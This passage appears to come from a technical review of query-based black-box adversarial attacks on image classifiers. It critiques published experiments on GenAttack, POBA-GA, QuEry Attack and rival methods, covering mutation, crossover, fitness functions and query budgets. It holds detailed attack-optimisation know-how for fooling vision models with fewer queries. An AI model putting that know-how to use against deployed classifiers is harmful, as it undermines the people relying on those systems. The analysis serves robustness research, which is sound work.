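The best mutation rate also depends on how far the search has got. Suppose each of five children flips k random signs of a vertex that has reached a share G of the maximum gain. The expected drop in gain grows with kG, while the spread grows with √k. The best k is roughly 0.34/G², or about 3,400 flips at 1% of the maximum, 34 at 10%, and one or two at 50%. GenAttack's decaying schedule moves in the right direction, but its mutations are smaller than flips. A flip moves a value by 2ε and a GenAttack mutation moves it by at most 0.4ε, so crossing the box takes at least five mutations at the initial range and 14 at the minimum range.

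The main theorem on crossover concerns OneMax, the function that counts the 1s in a string, which corresponds to the linear model with equal derivatives. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2014) proves that adding uniform crossover cuts the leading term from e·n ln n to at most (e/2)·n ln n. On the grid, this would save about 384,000 of the 769,000 queries.

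Crossover's gain comes from mutations that fix one bit and break another. Such a mutation leaves the fitness unchanged, so a mutation-only search doesn't benefit from it. If the population keeps both the original string and the mutant, crossover can combine them. The two differ in two positions, and each has a different one right. A child gets both right with probability ¼, one with probability ½ and neither with probability ¼. On average, its fitness still equals that of its parents, as the linear calculation requires, but selection keeps the children with both right. Because crossover makes these neutral mutations useful, the best mutation rate rises from 1/n to about 1.618/n.

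Sudholt's theorem assumes that parents and children compete for places in the next generation, that ties go to the less duplicated candidates, that selection never favours a worse parent, and that the population size grows more slowly than (ln n)/(ln ln n). That expression is 4.4 for the grid. A condition about growth can't rule a single population size in or out, but GenAttack's six is not clearly small compared with 4.4. GenAttack also replaces every candidate except the elite in each generation, so an equally good variant lasts only one generation unless it becomes a parent.

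Crossover's advantage can also depend on population size when derivatives are unequal. In Sudholt's experiments on linear functions with random weights, a genetic algorithm that kept only two candidates and always bred from the best lost its advantage because it could not retain slightly worse strings with useful parts. A version with a population of five was significantly faster than the best mutation-only algorithm. GenAttack has a similar population of six, but Sudholt's experiment used bit strings and a mutation rate tuned to reaching the optimum.

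Weak selection can also undo the benefit of crossover. Sudholt reports results by Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt on the Simple GA, a textbook algorithm that selects parents in proportion to fitness and replaces the whole population each generation. With small populations, it needs exponential time on OneMax even with crossover, because its candidates have such similar fitness that selection is almost random. GenAttack avoids this through elitism and a low selection temperature.

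Crossover can more than halve the time if the algorithm uses it differently. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm mutates one parent heavily, picks the best mutant, and crosses it with the original parent to undo some of the damage from mutation. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) proves a speed-up on OneMax that grows slowly with n. GenAttack crosses first and mutates second, so a bad mutation can only be repaired in a later generation.

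### What fails if the fitness curves

The evidence for linearity is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of the fast gradient sign method as support for it, since one step at ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the segments on which a network is exactly linear and found more breaks in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. An image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same segment, which the paper treats as a refutation of the linear explanation. However, a function with many small breaks can still be nearly straight, so the number of breaks does not show how wrong the predicted gain is.

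Targeted attacks have their own source of curvature. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, GenAttack's fitness equals the target's raw score minus the logarithm of Σ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ are the raw scores of the other classes. This fitness would curve downward even if every raw score were linear in the input. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for the original class, 4 for a second class and 0 for the target. Lowering the original class from 5 to 3 raises the fitness by 1.00. Lowering it from 3 to 1 adds only 0.26, because the second class now dominates the sum. The useful direction has changed, so signs that were right at the start may now be wrong.

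If the objective curves downward enough, the best perturbation need not be a vertex of the box. Suppose the gain from changing one value by δ is gδ − cδ²/2. It peaks at δ = g/c, which lies inside the box whenever g is smaller than cε. Large mutations that would help on a straight slope then overshoot the peak, which is a reason to shrink the mutation range α as the search proceeds.

Crossover works less well when the effect of one value depends on another. Suppose the fitness gain is the product δ₁δ₂. The parents (ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε) both gain ε², but half of their children have one value of each sign and lose ε², so the average child gains nothing. Parents that score well through different coordinated patterns can thus produce children worse than either. The runtime guarantees also stop holding, since Droste and colleagues proved that the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time on some polynomials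 of degree two.

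## Experiments that vary the population, operators and fitness function

The theorems and the linear model suggest what each part of a genetic attack might contribute. Measuring these contributions on a real classifier requires changing one part while keeping the others fixed. Few published experiments on image attacks do this. Most researchers changed several parts at once, or reported that one setting beat another without giving the numbers.

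### GenAttack with and without its ImageNet additions

The largest published effect comes from two additions Alzantot and colleagues made for ImageNet, the 96 × 96 noise grid and the decaying mutation settings. They attacked 100 images at ε = 0.05, each with a random target class, and compared the full method with a plain genetic algorithm. Both succeeded on every image against Inception-v3, but the plain algorithm needed a median of 97,493 queries and the full method 11,081, a factor of 8.8. Against a version of that network trained on adversarial examples from other models, the additions cut the median from 163,995 to 21,966, a factor of 7.5.

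Separating the effects of the two additions requires testing four versions: neither addition, the grid alone, the decay alone, and both. Alzantot and colleagues report only two of these, and they describe the plain version inconsistently. In the note to their results, it has neither addition, but in their list of settings, every ImageNet attack uses the decaying mutation settings and only the grid varies. If the list is right, the grid accounts for the whole improvement. The released code supports the note, because its instructions give the basic ImageNet attack a fixed ρ of 0.005.

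Either way, the grid probably accounts for most of the 8.8-fold fall in queries, since it has 9.7 times fewer values than the full image. In the linear model, a mutation-only search that must reach a fixed share of the maximum gain needs queries roughly in proportion to the number of values. The table shows each of GenAttack's medians divided by the number of values in the search.

| Attack | ε | Values searched | Median queries | Queries per value |
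|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.30 | 784 | 996 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.05 | 3,072 | 804 | 0.26 |
| Inception-v3, plain | 0.05 | 268,203 | 97,493 | 0.36 |
| Inception-v3, grid and decay | 0.05 | 27,648 | 11,081 | 0.40 |

The three attacks at ε = 0.05 use between 0.26 and 0.40 queries per value, although the number of values varies 87-fold. The full ImageNet method uses slightly more queries per value than the plain one, so the decay schedule does not visibly reduce them. The MNIST attack uses far more queries per value despite a bound six times larger, so the number of values isn't the only influence on the query count. The classifiers, the number of classes and the mutation settings also differ between rows. A run with the grid and fixed mutation settings would isolate the effect of the decay schedule, but Alzantot and colleagues did not publish one.

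### Population size and mutation rate

Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after an experiment on 20 images, in which they plotted the mean number of queries and the mean number of generations before success for each population size. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries per generation. Six was a compromise between queries and generations, so it may not be the size that uses the fewest queries. Fewer generations help an attacker who submits each generation as one batch and wants to finish quickly, but only the number of queries matters to an attacker with a fixed query limit.

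A larger population saves queries only if it does something that repeated mutation of one image cannot, such as combining different candidates or escaping from a dead end. Suppose each child is a mutated copy of the elite, and the children's fitness is normally distributed around the elite's with standard deviation σ. One child per generation then raises the elite's fitness by 0.40σ on average, since elitism discards any child worse than the elite. The best of five children raises it by 1.17σ but uses five queries, so the gain is 0.23σ per query. Five children do worse per query even if mutation usually does harm, because the best improvement among them can never exceed the sum of their separate improvements.

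Twenty images is also a small sample for a mean, since query counts vary widely between images. *GenGradAttack* (Agarwal and Pope) lists two successful attacks on ImageNet images that took 96 and 5,986 queries. One hard image in a sample of 20 could determine which population size looks best.

The evidence on mutation rates conflicts. Alzantot and colleagues plotted the number of queries until success for several fixed values of ρ and for the decaying schedule. They found the schedule best but do not give the numbers in the text. Their result agrees with the linear model, in which the best number of changes per child falls as the attack progresses. Agarwal and Pope, whose attack extends GenAttack, report that a fixed rate beat the other strategies they tried. They show no data, and their printed algorithm still updates ρ and α in every generation. Their attack also moves each child along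 an estimated gradient, which might change the best mutation rate, but they did not test this.

### Adding a gradient step to each child

GenGradAttack differs from GenAttack only after crossover, when it estimates the gradient at the child by finite differences, rescales it, and moves the child along it. Agarwal and Pope report a median of 7,254 queries on Inception-v3, against 11,201 for GenAttack (35% fewer), and 12,623 against 21,329 on the adversarially trained version (41% fewer).

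The savings are doubtful because estimating the gradients also takes queries. The formula Agarwal and Pope give uses two queries per input value, as in ZOO. On a 96 × 96 grid, one gradient for one child would take 55,296 queries, more than seven times the median they report for an entire attack. They do not mention an estimate that needs fewer queries or explain how they count these queries.

The individual results for GenGradAttack suggest that its query counts leave out the gradient queries. Four successful attacks are listed, with 26, 96, 5,986 and 42,956 queries. Each count is one more than a multiple of five, which matches the 5g + 1 queries that GenAttack's code reports for g generations with a population of six. If each child had taken a fixed number k of queries, subtracting one from the two MNIST counts, 26 and 42,956, would give multiples of 5k. The results are 5 × 5 and 5 × 8,591,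 so k can only be 1. The attack with 96 counted queries also took 367 seconds, or nearly four seconds per query. That would be slow for evaluating one image on Inception-v3, but not if each counted query came with many uncounted ones. If the gradient queries are missing, GenGradAttack may well need more queries than GenAttack.

Another problem is that the printed algorithm adjusts the child along the gradient but then mutates and stores the unadjusted child, so the gradient step has no effect on the next generation. The code may do something different, but the published description cannot explain the reported improvement.

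### What the fitness function rewards

GenAttack's fitness leaves out the size of the perturbation because clipping enforces the bound. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) drops the fixed bound and includes the size in the fitness. The attack is mainly untargeted. While the model classifies the image correctly, the fitness is the probability of the second-ranked class minus that of the true class. Once the model misclassifies the image, the fitness is the probability of the top class minus that of the true class, minus a penalty for size. On VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, the attack first succeeded after 536 queries on average and used 3,786 in total, so about 86% of its queries went to shrinking a perturbation that already worked.

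Chen, Su and colleagues compared two measures of perturbation size in this fitness function. One was Euclidean distance. The other, which they call Z, passes the change at each pixel through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results, so that very small changes count for little. Both versions succeeded on 96% of images with 5,000 queries. The version that penalized Z produced perturbations 25% smaller in Euclidean distance, even though the other version penalized that distance directly.

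The difference between the two versions is not necessarily due to Z, because they did not penalize size equally. Reducing the change at a pixel from 0.10 to 0.09 lowers its Euclidean size by 10% but lowers Z by 16%, so with the same weight on both penalties, the search under Z is rewarded more for the same reduction. Chen, Su and colleagues show separately that a heavier weight gives smaller perturbations and less confident errors. A heavier weight on the Euclidean penalty might therefore have removed the difference, but they did not test one.

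POBA-GA's selection formula has the same sign problem as GenAttack's printed crossover formula. Each candidate's probability of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the sum of all fitness values. Before the first success every fitness value is negative, so the formula favours the worse candidates. Chen, Su and colleagues give a worked example with only positive values, for which the formula behaves correctly. If their code follows the formula, the search makes progress before its first success because only the fittest of the parents and children survive into the next generation.

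*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of fitness functions. Its attack uses a generative adversarial network, whose trained generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image of a requested class. The genetic algorithm evolves the latent vector, which has 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one has no original photograph and no bound ε. An image counts as an attack if the classifier gives it a label other than the requested class.

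Nesmachnow and Toutouh tried two fitness functions with 30 runs per class. The first function is

f₁ = 1 − (highest probability),

which rewards an unsure classifier. The second is

f₂ = (1 − gap between the two highest probabilities) + (1 − probability of the requested class),

which also rewards lowering the score of the correct answer. On MNIST, 24% of the images generated under f₁ were attacks, compared with 35% under f₂. On CIFAR-10 the shares were 58% and 75%. These percentages refer to all the images that the search produced, so they are not comparable to an attack success rate per original image.

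f₁ often produced confusion without an error. On CIFAR-10 it generated 247,634 images that the classifier still labelled correctly but by a margin under 0.1, compared with 38,153 for f₂. This makes sense, because f₁ is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, and nothing in it favours a wrong answer over a right one. The advantage of f₂ was not universal, since it found fewer attacks on the digits 6 and 9. It is also unclear which half of f₂ helped. Nesmachnow and Toutouh did not run the search with only the probability of the requested class, which is the simplest untargeted fitness.

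Nesmachnow and Toutouh use tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and picks the fittest. Unlike GenAttack's softmax selection, it depends only on how the candidates rank, so rescaling the fitness without changing the order has no effect. Their comparison of fitness functions therefore shows the effect of what the functions reward, not how they scale the reward.

### Where the search starts

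*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduced QuEry Attack, an untargeted attack with a population of 70. Each starting candidate covers the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, each of which shifts its pixels by +ε or −ε in each colour channel. Mutation adds +2ε or −2ε to a square of pixels and then clips the result. Both ideas come from Square Attack, a random-search method that has no population and exploits the sensitivity of convolutional networks to such patterns.

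The starting images alone often fooled the model. At ε = 24/255, or about 0.09, the median attack on each of three ImageNet classifiers took one query, so the first striped candidate succeeded for at least half of the images. At ε = 12/255 the medians were 22, 13 and 1. Scoring the starting population takes 70 queries, so at least half of these attacks succeeded before any crossover or mutation. On ImageNet, the median attack needed evolution only at ε = 6/255, about 0.02, where the medians were 276, 211 and 77 queries. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that their start is very potent, but they did not test the genetic algorithm starting from ordinary random noise, or the stripes without the genetic algorithm. The results at larger bounds therefore show how well the stripes work but provide almost no evidence about evolution.

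QuEry Attack follows one recommendation derived from the linear model. Every value starts at +ε or −ε, and a mutation of 2ε followed by clipping either flips a value to the opposite limit or leaves it unchanged. The search therefore moves between vertices of the allowed box and avoids the inward drift that clipping causes in GenAttack. Lapid and colleagues also added a penalty on the Euclidean distance from the original to the fitness function, because most of the successful images lay on the edge of the box. This penalty is nearly useless when every value is at a limit, because all candidates are then equally far from the original, except where a pixel has reached black or white.

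POBA-GA also starts from unusual noise. Chen, Su and colleagues vary the noise's strength and the number and size of its points from candidate to candidate, to give crossover more varied material, but they do not compare this with a uniform start. MGAAttack starts from perturbations that fool a substitute model. It also replaces GenAttack's breeding with a microbial genetic algorithm, which compares two candidates at a time, keeps the better one, and copies part of it into the other. A direct comparison between MGAAttack and GenAttack would therefore measure the combined effect of both changes.

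### Whether crossover helps

GenAttack, POBA-GA, QuEry Attack, GenGradAttack and the latent-space attack all use crossover, but none of their accompanying experiments isolates its effect. Alzantot and colleagues varied the population and the mutation rate but kept crossover the same. Lapid and colleagues tried crossover with one and two cutting points and preferred two, but they gave no figures and did not compare either version with an attack that omits crossover.

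Chen, Su and colleagues varied how often crossover happens. Fitness rose faster at higher crossover probabilities, so they set the probability to 1. Their explanation shows that this result is weak evidence about the value of combining parents. When POBA-GA skips crossover, the child is a copy of its parent, and mutation then almost never changes it. With a crossover probability of one half, about half of the queries therefore go to images whose scores the attacker already knows. The experiment mainly measured the effect of those wasted queries. A fair comparison would use a version without crossover that mutates every child.

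Mutation is so rare in POBA-GA that the attack is close to a test of crossover without mutation. Under the published rule, each child has a 0.001 probability of mutating on ImageNet. The average attack on VGG19 uses 3,786 queries, so it includes about four mutated children, with fewer than one on average before the first success. Selection and crossover of the starting noise are enough to fool the model in most of these untargeted attacks. The noise alone may be enough, but Chen, Su and colleagues did not report how many images the starting population already fooled.

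Nesmachnow and Toutouh tested crossover probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and got the best results with 0.75 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. They did not include zero. They also compared their algorithm with a local search that mutates a single latent vector and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With the same number of evaluations, the genetic algorithm produced more attacks for every class, 28% more in total on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10. (They print 21.64% and 26.65%, which are shares of the genetic algorithm's own total.)

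This is the best evidence that a population with crossover beats mutation alone, but the local search lacks both a population and crossover, so the absence of either could explain the difference. The comparison also counts every fooling image generated during the run, so a population that has settled in a region full of them can keep adding to its total by producing similar ones. Nesmachnow and Toutouh do not report how many queries the first success takes, which is what an attacker with a limited query budget needs to know.

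Crossover rarely combines two different mutants in the Affine Genetic Attack from *IGAff* (Echim, Preda and colleagues, 2025). Each generation starts with three copies of the best candidate. Each copy has a 30% chance of mutation, which slightly rotates, shifts, scales and shears the image and adds noise. The first two copies then have a 30% chance of exchanging their top rows. Both copies mutate and then exchange rows in only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of generations, so at least one such combination occurs in about one in six runs of the default seven generations. In about a third of generations no copy mutates, and all three queries return a score the attacker already has. *IGAff* also tests a simpler attack that applies random affine changes without a genetic algorithm. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crossover, because the simpler attack also adds no noise and always starts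 again from the original image.

In 1995, Terry Jones described the "headless chicken" test, which isolates the effect of crossover. The experimenter runs the genetic algorithm normally, then runs it again with the second parent in every crossover replaced by a randomly generated candidate and everything else unchanged. If the two runs do equally well, crossover is only acting as a large mutation, and the population contributes nothing through recombination. If the normal run does better, the second parent must carry useful information that evolution has accumulated.

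GenAttack would need adjusting for this test. Its code sets each parent's share of the child from the parents' selection probabilities, which would give a random parent almost no share, so the experimenter should fix the share in both runs. The random parent's share should not be too large either. In the linear model with equal derivatives, a child that takes half its values from a random parent loses half of the first parent's gain on average. On the 96 × 96 grid, the best of five such children would stop improving on the parent at about 0.7% of the maximum gain, barely better than the starting noise. Normal crossover would do much better, but only because the random parent is so destructive. Parents in a real population resemble each other after a few generations, so crossing them changes much less.

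A control with steps of the right size would avoid this problem. The experimenter takes the differences between the two real parents, shuffles their positions in the grid, and adds as many of them to the first parent as crossover would have copied. This child is about as far from the first parent as a normal one, but its changes are in random positions. If normal crossover still needed fewer queries, the advantage would have to come from how the second parent's values are arranged.

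The experimenter should also record how often selection picks two different parents, because normal crossover has no effect when both parents are the same. In QuEry Attack, every crossover adds one unmutated child and two mutated ones to the next generation, so counting how often an unmutated child becomes the new elite would show whether recombination ever makes progress without mutation. This count requires no extra queries.

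## Query counts compared with other attacks on images

Few experiments isolate the effect of a single genetic operator, but several compare a complete genetic attack with other attacks. In the best-known comparison, Alzantot and colleagues claimed in 2018 that GenAttack used over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO, which estimates gradients one input value at a time. Later comparisons with newer attacks were much less favourable to GenAttack.

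### GenAttack against its contemporaries

Alzantot and colleagues attacked the same networks as the ZOO paper, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The networks classified all of these images correctly, and the researchers chose one random target class for each image. GenAttack could use up to 100,000 queries per image on the two small datasets and 1,000,000 on ImageNet.

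| Model | ε | ZOO success | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

GenAttack's median query counts are lower than ZOO's by factors of about 2,100 and 2,600 on the small datasets and 236 on Inception-v3. Some of that gap may come from the attacks' different goals. ZOO has no fixed bound, so Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's ε to the largest change ZOO made to any value, averaged over its successes. GenAttack stops at the first image inside this bound that fools the model, while ZOO's loss also rewards shrinking a perturbation that already works. Alzantot and colleagues do not say whether ZOO's counts end at its first success. Even if nine tenths of ZOO's queries were used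 to shrink working perturbations, GenAttack would still have used over 200 times fewer queries on the small datasets and about 24 times fewer on Inception-v3.

GenAttack's lead over two newer attacks was much smaller. On Inception-v3, AutoZOOM needed a median of 13,099 queries and the attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 14,737. Alzantot and colleagues counted queries up to the first success for all three attacks, but did not report success rates for the other two. AutoZOOM also changed some pixel values by 0.75, fifteen times GenAttack's bound. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues used the same bound as GenAttack and produced a slightly smaller Euclidean distance.

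Both of these rival attacks estimate gradients, and both used at least 177 times fewer queries than ZOO. Most of GenAttack's advantage over ZOO therefore did not depend on its genetic algorithm, since gradient estimation could save nearly as many queries when it did not work one value at a time. Without the 96 × 96 grid and the other ImageNet addition, GenAttack needed 97,493 queries, 6.6 times as many as the method of Ilyas and his co-authors.

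The remaining 25% lead over that method is also uncertain because the sample had only 100 images. If the natural logarithm of the query count has a standard deviation of 1 across images (a factor of 2.7 in either direction), the median of 100 images has a standard error of about 13%. The gap between 11,081 and 14,737 would then be about 1.6 standard errors if the two attacks ran on independent samples.

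### Medians that leave out the failures

Alzantot and colleagues computed every median over successful attacks only, which makes medians hard to compare when success rates differ. A lower query limit can reduce the median by excluding the images that need the most queries. For example, if an attack needs 100, 200, 400, 5,000 and 20,000 queries on five images, it succeeds on three of them with a limit of 1,000 queries, and its median is 200. With a limit of 100,000, it succeeds on all five and its median is 400.

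On Inception-v3, this effect makes ZOO look more efficient than it was. Its median covers only the 18 images on which it succeeded, so after 2.6 million queries it had fooled the model on only nine of the 100 images. GenAttack had fooled it on 50 after 11,081 queries, so the ratio of 236 understates GenAttack's lead. A fair ratio would compare the queries each attack needed to fool the model on the same share of all the images, but Alzantot and colleagues do not publish these numbers.

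Plotting each attack's success rate against the number of queries lets readers compare attacks at any query budget. The rate is calculated over all attempted images, so it includes failures.

### Five attacks under the same budget

Ughi and colleagues published such curves for five targeted attacks on ResNet50, an image classifier. They used pretrained versions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each with and without adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Every attack minimized the same loss, the negative of GenAttack's fitness, and was limited to 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 or 15,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they aimed each of 100 images at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attacks at each value of ε. On ImageNet, they ran 160 or 200 attacks at each value of ε. For the existing attacks, they used the public code with its developers' recommended settings.

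GenAttack's four rivals work as follows:

- Square Attack keeps one candidate. At each step it sets a randomly placed square of pixels to +ε or −ε and keeps the change if the loss falls.
- Parsimonious, the attack by Moon, An and Song, starts with every value at −ε and switches blocks of values to +ε when this lowers the loss. It starts with large blocks and splits them later.
- Frank-Wolfe estimates a gradient from score differences along random directions and carries over part of the previous step as momentum.
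- The fourth attack, which Ughi and colleagues developed, uses BOBYQA, a general-purpose optimizer that fits a simple function to recent scores and moves to the best point that function predicts.

Square and Parsimonious usually came first. The table shows the success rates that Ughi and colleagues give for the three strongest attacks.

| Network | ε | Queries allowed | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
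|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.10 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

GenAttack had the lowest success rate of the five attacks in every setting except ImageNet at ε = 0.1, where it did better than Frank-Wolfe.

Ughi and colleagues plot GenAttack's success rates without printing the numbers, but their other results give an upper limit. On the ImageNet network with ordinary training at ε = 0.05, Square's success rate was 1.66 times Frank-Wolfe's, and Frank-Wolfe did better than GenAttack. Square's rate cannot exceed 100%, so if the ratio of 1.66 refers to the end of the budget, Frank-Wolfe's rate was at most 60% and GenAttack's was lower. In Alzantot and colleagues' data, half of the attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded within 11,081 queries,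 so the success rate at 15,000 queries was at least 50%. The two studies used different networks, but their results are compatible. GenAttack probably performed about as well as Alzantot and colleagues reported, and other attacks performed better.

The difference was probably larger on CIFAR-10. According to Alzantot and colleagues' figures, GenAttack fooled their network on about 48% of all images within 804 queries. At the same bound, Square succeeded in 97% of attacks within 1,000 queries, though against a different network, the ResNet50.

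### Why attacks that stay at the corners did better

Square and Parsimonious search only the vertices of the allowed box, where the linear model places the best perturbation, and every change they try moves values by the full 2ε. *Superpixel Attack* (2025), a paper on a related method, justifies this restriction by noting that attacks mostly succeed even when they search only the boundary. In *GreedyPixel* (2025), Wang, Chang and colleagues checked 1,000 adversarial images from AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were at exactly +ε or −ε. GenAttack's mutations, by contrast, move a grid value by at most 0.4ε at the initial ImageNet settings, and in the published algorithm a value already at the limit can only stay there or move inward.

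However, the comparison by Ughi and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the vertices. Square and Parsimonious also change whole blocks of pixels and keep one candidate, while GenAttack keeps six. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack mutates 3,072 separate values, many of whose effects cancel out. On ImageNet, it uses a grid that makes its noise smooth. (Ughi and colleagues class it with attacks that tie randomly scattered pixels together, but GenAttack's paper and code use bilinear resizing.) Allowing Square to use intermediate values, or restricting GenAttack to vertices, would separate these explanations.

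The BOBYQA attack, introduced by Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, provides a partial test because it can use intermediate values. It takes 50 blocks of pixels and changes them one at a time. With a score for the starting point, this gives 51 scores, enough to fit a linear function. About five more queries then move the perturbation to the best point that the function predicts. The perturbation usually reaches a corner of the region within those five steps and then stops moving, even though the attack could have kept it inside the region.

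They also tried a quadratic function, which can represent curvature. In an attack on one MNIST image, it lowered the loss as much per round as the linear function but took more queries to set up. This is weak evidence that the loss is nearly linear over steps of this size.

The BOBYQA attack also needs few queries because it searches in blocks. On ImageNet it starts with a 4 × 4 grid in each colour channel and doubles the resolution after each sweep. At 56 queries per 50 blocks, the sweeps from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 take about 4,650 queries, and the 64 × 64 sweep would take another 13,800. A budget of 15,000 queries therefore runs out during the 64 × 64 sweep, when each block covers about 22 pixels of a 299 × 299 image. The attack competes with the best methods even though it never adjusts pixels individually.

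The earlier study compared BOBYQA with GenAttack, Square and Parsimonious on Inception-v3, which GenAttack also targeted, and on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. BOBYQA did best at small perturbation bounds, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02 its success rate was 1.15 times that of Square. At large bounds, Ughi and colleagues recommended Parsimonious for large images and Square for small ones. They did not recommend GenAttack for any setting.

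The ranking of the three leading attacks changes from one network to another. In the later study, Square had a success rate of 20% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 at ε = 0.005, 50% higher than BOBYQA's, although BOBYQA had previously done best at small bounds. On ImageNet at the smallest bound, BOBYQA's rate was 1.42 times Square's. On ImageNet with ordinary training, Parsimonious was on average 4.5 percentage points behind Square, but the table shows it 26 points ahead at ε = 0.1 after adversarial training.

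Ughi and colleagues also tested the three leading attacks, Parsimonious, Square and BOBYQA, when they could change only the 1,000 values with the highest local contrast, without grouping them into blocks. On CIFAR-10, Parsimonious and Square performed almost identically at large bounds, Parsimonious did better at ε = 0.05, and BOBYQA did best at the smallest bounds. On ImageNet, none of the three succeeded on any image within 15,000 queries. This fits the linear model, because 1,000 values are under 0.4% of the 268,203 in an ImageNet image, and their combined effect is much smaller than that of all the values.

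### Seven general-purpose optimizers in 2026

Zarzecki and Arabas compared optimizers rather than purpose-built attacks. They ran seven metaheuristics (general search procedures that assume little about the function they optimize) from a software library with default settings. The seven were a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three self-adjusting variants of differential evolution (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimizer, and INFO. Each held 500 candidates for up to 500 generations, which allows about 250,000 queries per image. The attacks were untargeted, and the objective was the negative logarithm of the true class's score minus a weighted penalty on the perturbation's size.

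The genetic algorithm gave the best result on CIFAR-10, changing the classifier's answer on 97.40% of images at ε = 0.2 with a penalty weight of 0.1, ahead of SHADE at 89.61%. The rates are all multiples of 1/77, so the sample was probably 77 images and the gap would be six images. The ImageNet rates are multiples of 1/20. Zarzecki and Arabas did not include GenAttack, Square or any other purpose-built attack, so their results only compare the seven optimizers with each other.

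The bounds are also large. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can change each value by up to 51 of the 255 steps between black and white, four times what GenAttack used on CIFAR-10. At 0.2, 34 of the 35 combinations of method and penalty weight changed most CIFAR-10 labels, but at 0.1 only ten did, although Zarzecki and Arabas report that most methods did so at both bounds.

The column for the number of queries before the first success apparently counts generations of 500 candidates each. Without the penalty, its average on CIFAR-10 is exactly 1.0, with a standard deviation of zero, for every method that succeeded. If the column counted queries, the first candidate would have fooled the model in every successful attack. The value of 4.2 for the 97.40% result therefore means about 2,100 queries.

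Under this reading, the search contributed almost nothing when there was no penalty. At ε = 0.2, the genetic algorithm fooled the model on 44 of the 77 images, always in the first generation. Its successful perturbations had an average root mean square of 0.1110, just under the 0.1155 of uniform random noise. If the runs on the other 33 images lasted the full 500 generations, each used about 250,000 queries without success.

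It is odd that the penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 57% to 97%, because penalizing size does not make a wrong answer easier to reach. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty draws the population towards tighter perturbations that still cross the decision boundary. But the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations were no smaller with the penalty (0.1115) than without it (0.1110). The average objective was also higher with the penalty (2.63) than without it (1.69), even after subtracting the penalty. The search without a penalty therefore did worse at lowering the true class's score, which was its only goal. Its runs may have stalled or ended early for a technical reason, so these results are weak evidence of how hard the attack is without a penalty.

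The penalty also seems to use the plain Euclidean length of the perturbation, not the squared length in the printed formula. At ε = 0.01 and a weight of 100, the genetic algorithm's average objective is −28.85, close in size to the penalty of about 28.8 that the plain length gives. The squared length would give only 8.3.

The genetic algorithm's lead depends on the penalty weight. At ε = 0.2 with no penalty, differential evolution fooled the model on 46 images and the genetic algorithm on 44. With a weight of 100, the grey wolf optimizer succeeded on 61 and the genetic algorithm on 49. Tuning the penalty for each method might change the ranking again, and Zarzecki and Arabas list parameter tuning as future work.

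### Whether the problem has many local optima

Zarzecki and Arabas argue that attacks need global optimizers because the objective has many local optima, points where every small change makes things worse but a better point exists elsewhere. This would be a reason to keep a population, since a single candidate could get stuck. To test for local optima, they ran a local search with 1,000 random seeds per image. The search starts from the original image, picks a value at random, raises it by a small step, and keeps the change if the objective does not fall. Once the model errs, the search stops raising values and reduces each changed value as far as it can while keeping the wrong answer. Different seeds ended at different perturbations, which they take as proof of many local optima.

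The conclusion does not follow, because the search stops at the first error, not at a local optimum. Suppose an image has two values, the objective rises with the sum of their changes, and the model errs once the sum reaches 0.10. With steps of 0.05, three seeds may end at (0.10, 0), (0.05, 0.05) and (0, 0.10). The reduction phase cannot shrink any of these changes, because any reduction restores the correct answer. The endpoints differ even though the objective has only one maximum, at the corner of the box where both changes are largest.

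Neural networks are nonlinear, so the objective may well have many local optima. A better test would be to continue each run until no step improves the objective, then compare the final values. Another would be to check for a dip in the objective along paths between two endpoints. In the example, the objective is constant along the straight line from (0.10, 0) to (0, 0.10).

Local optima, if they exist, do not seem to stop the best attacks often. Square is a local search that keeps one candidate and accepts only improvements, yet it succeeded in 97% of targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 within 1,000 queries. It should have failed much more often if local optima were a frequent obstacle at that bound.

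### The strongest score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

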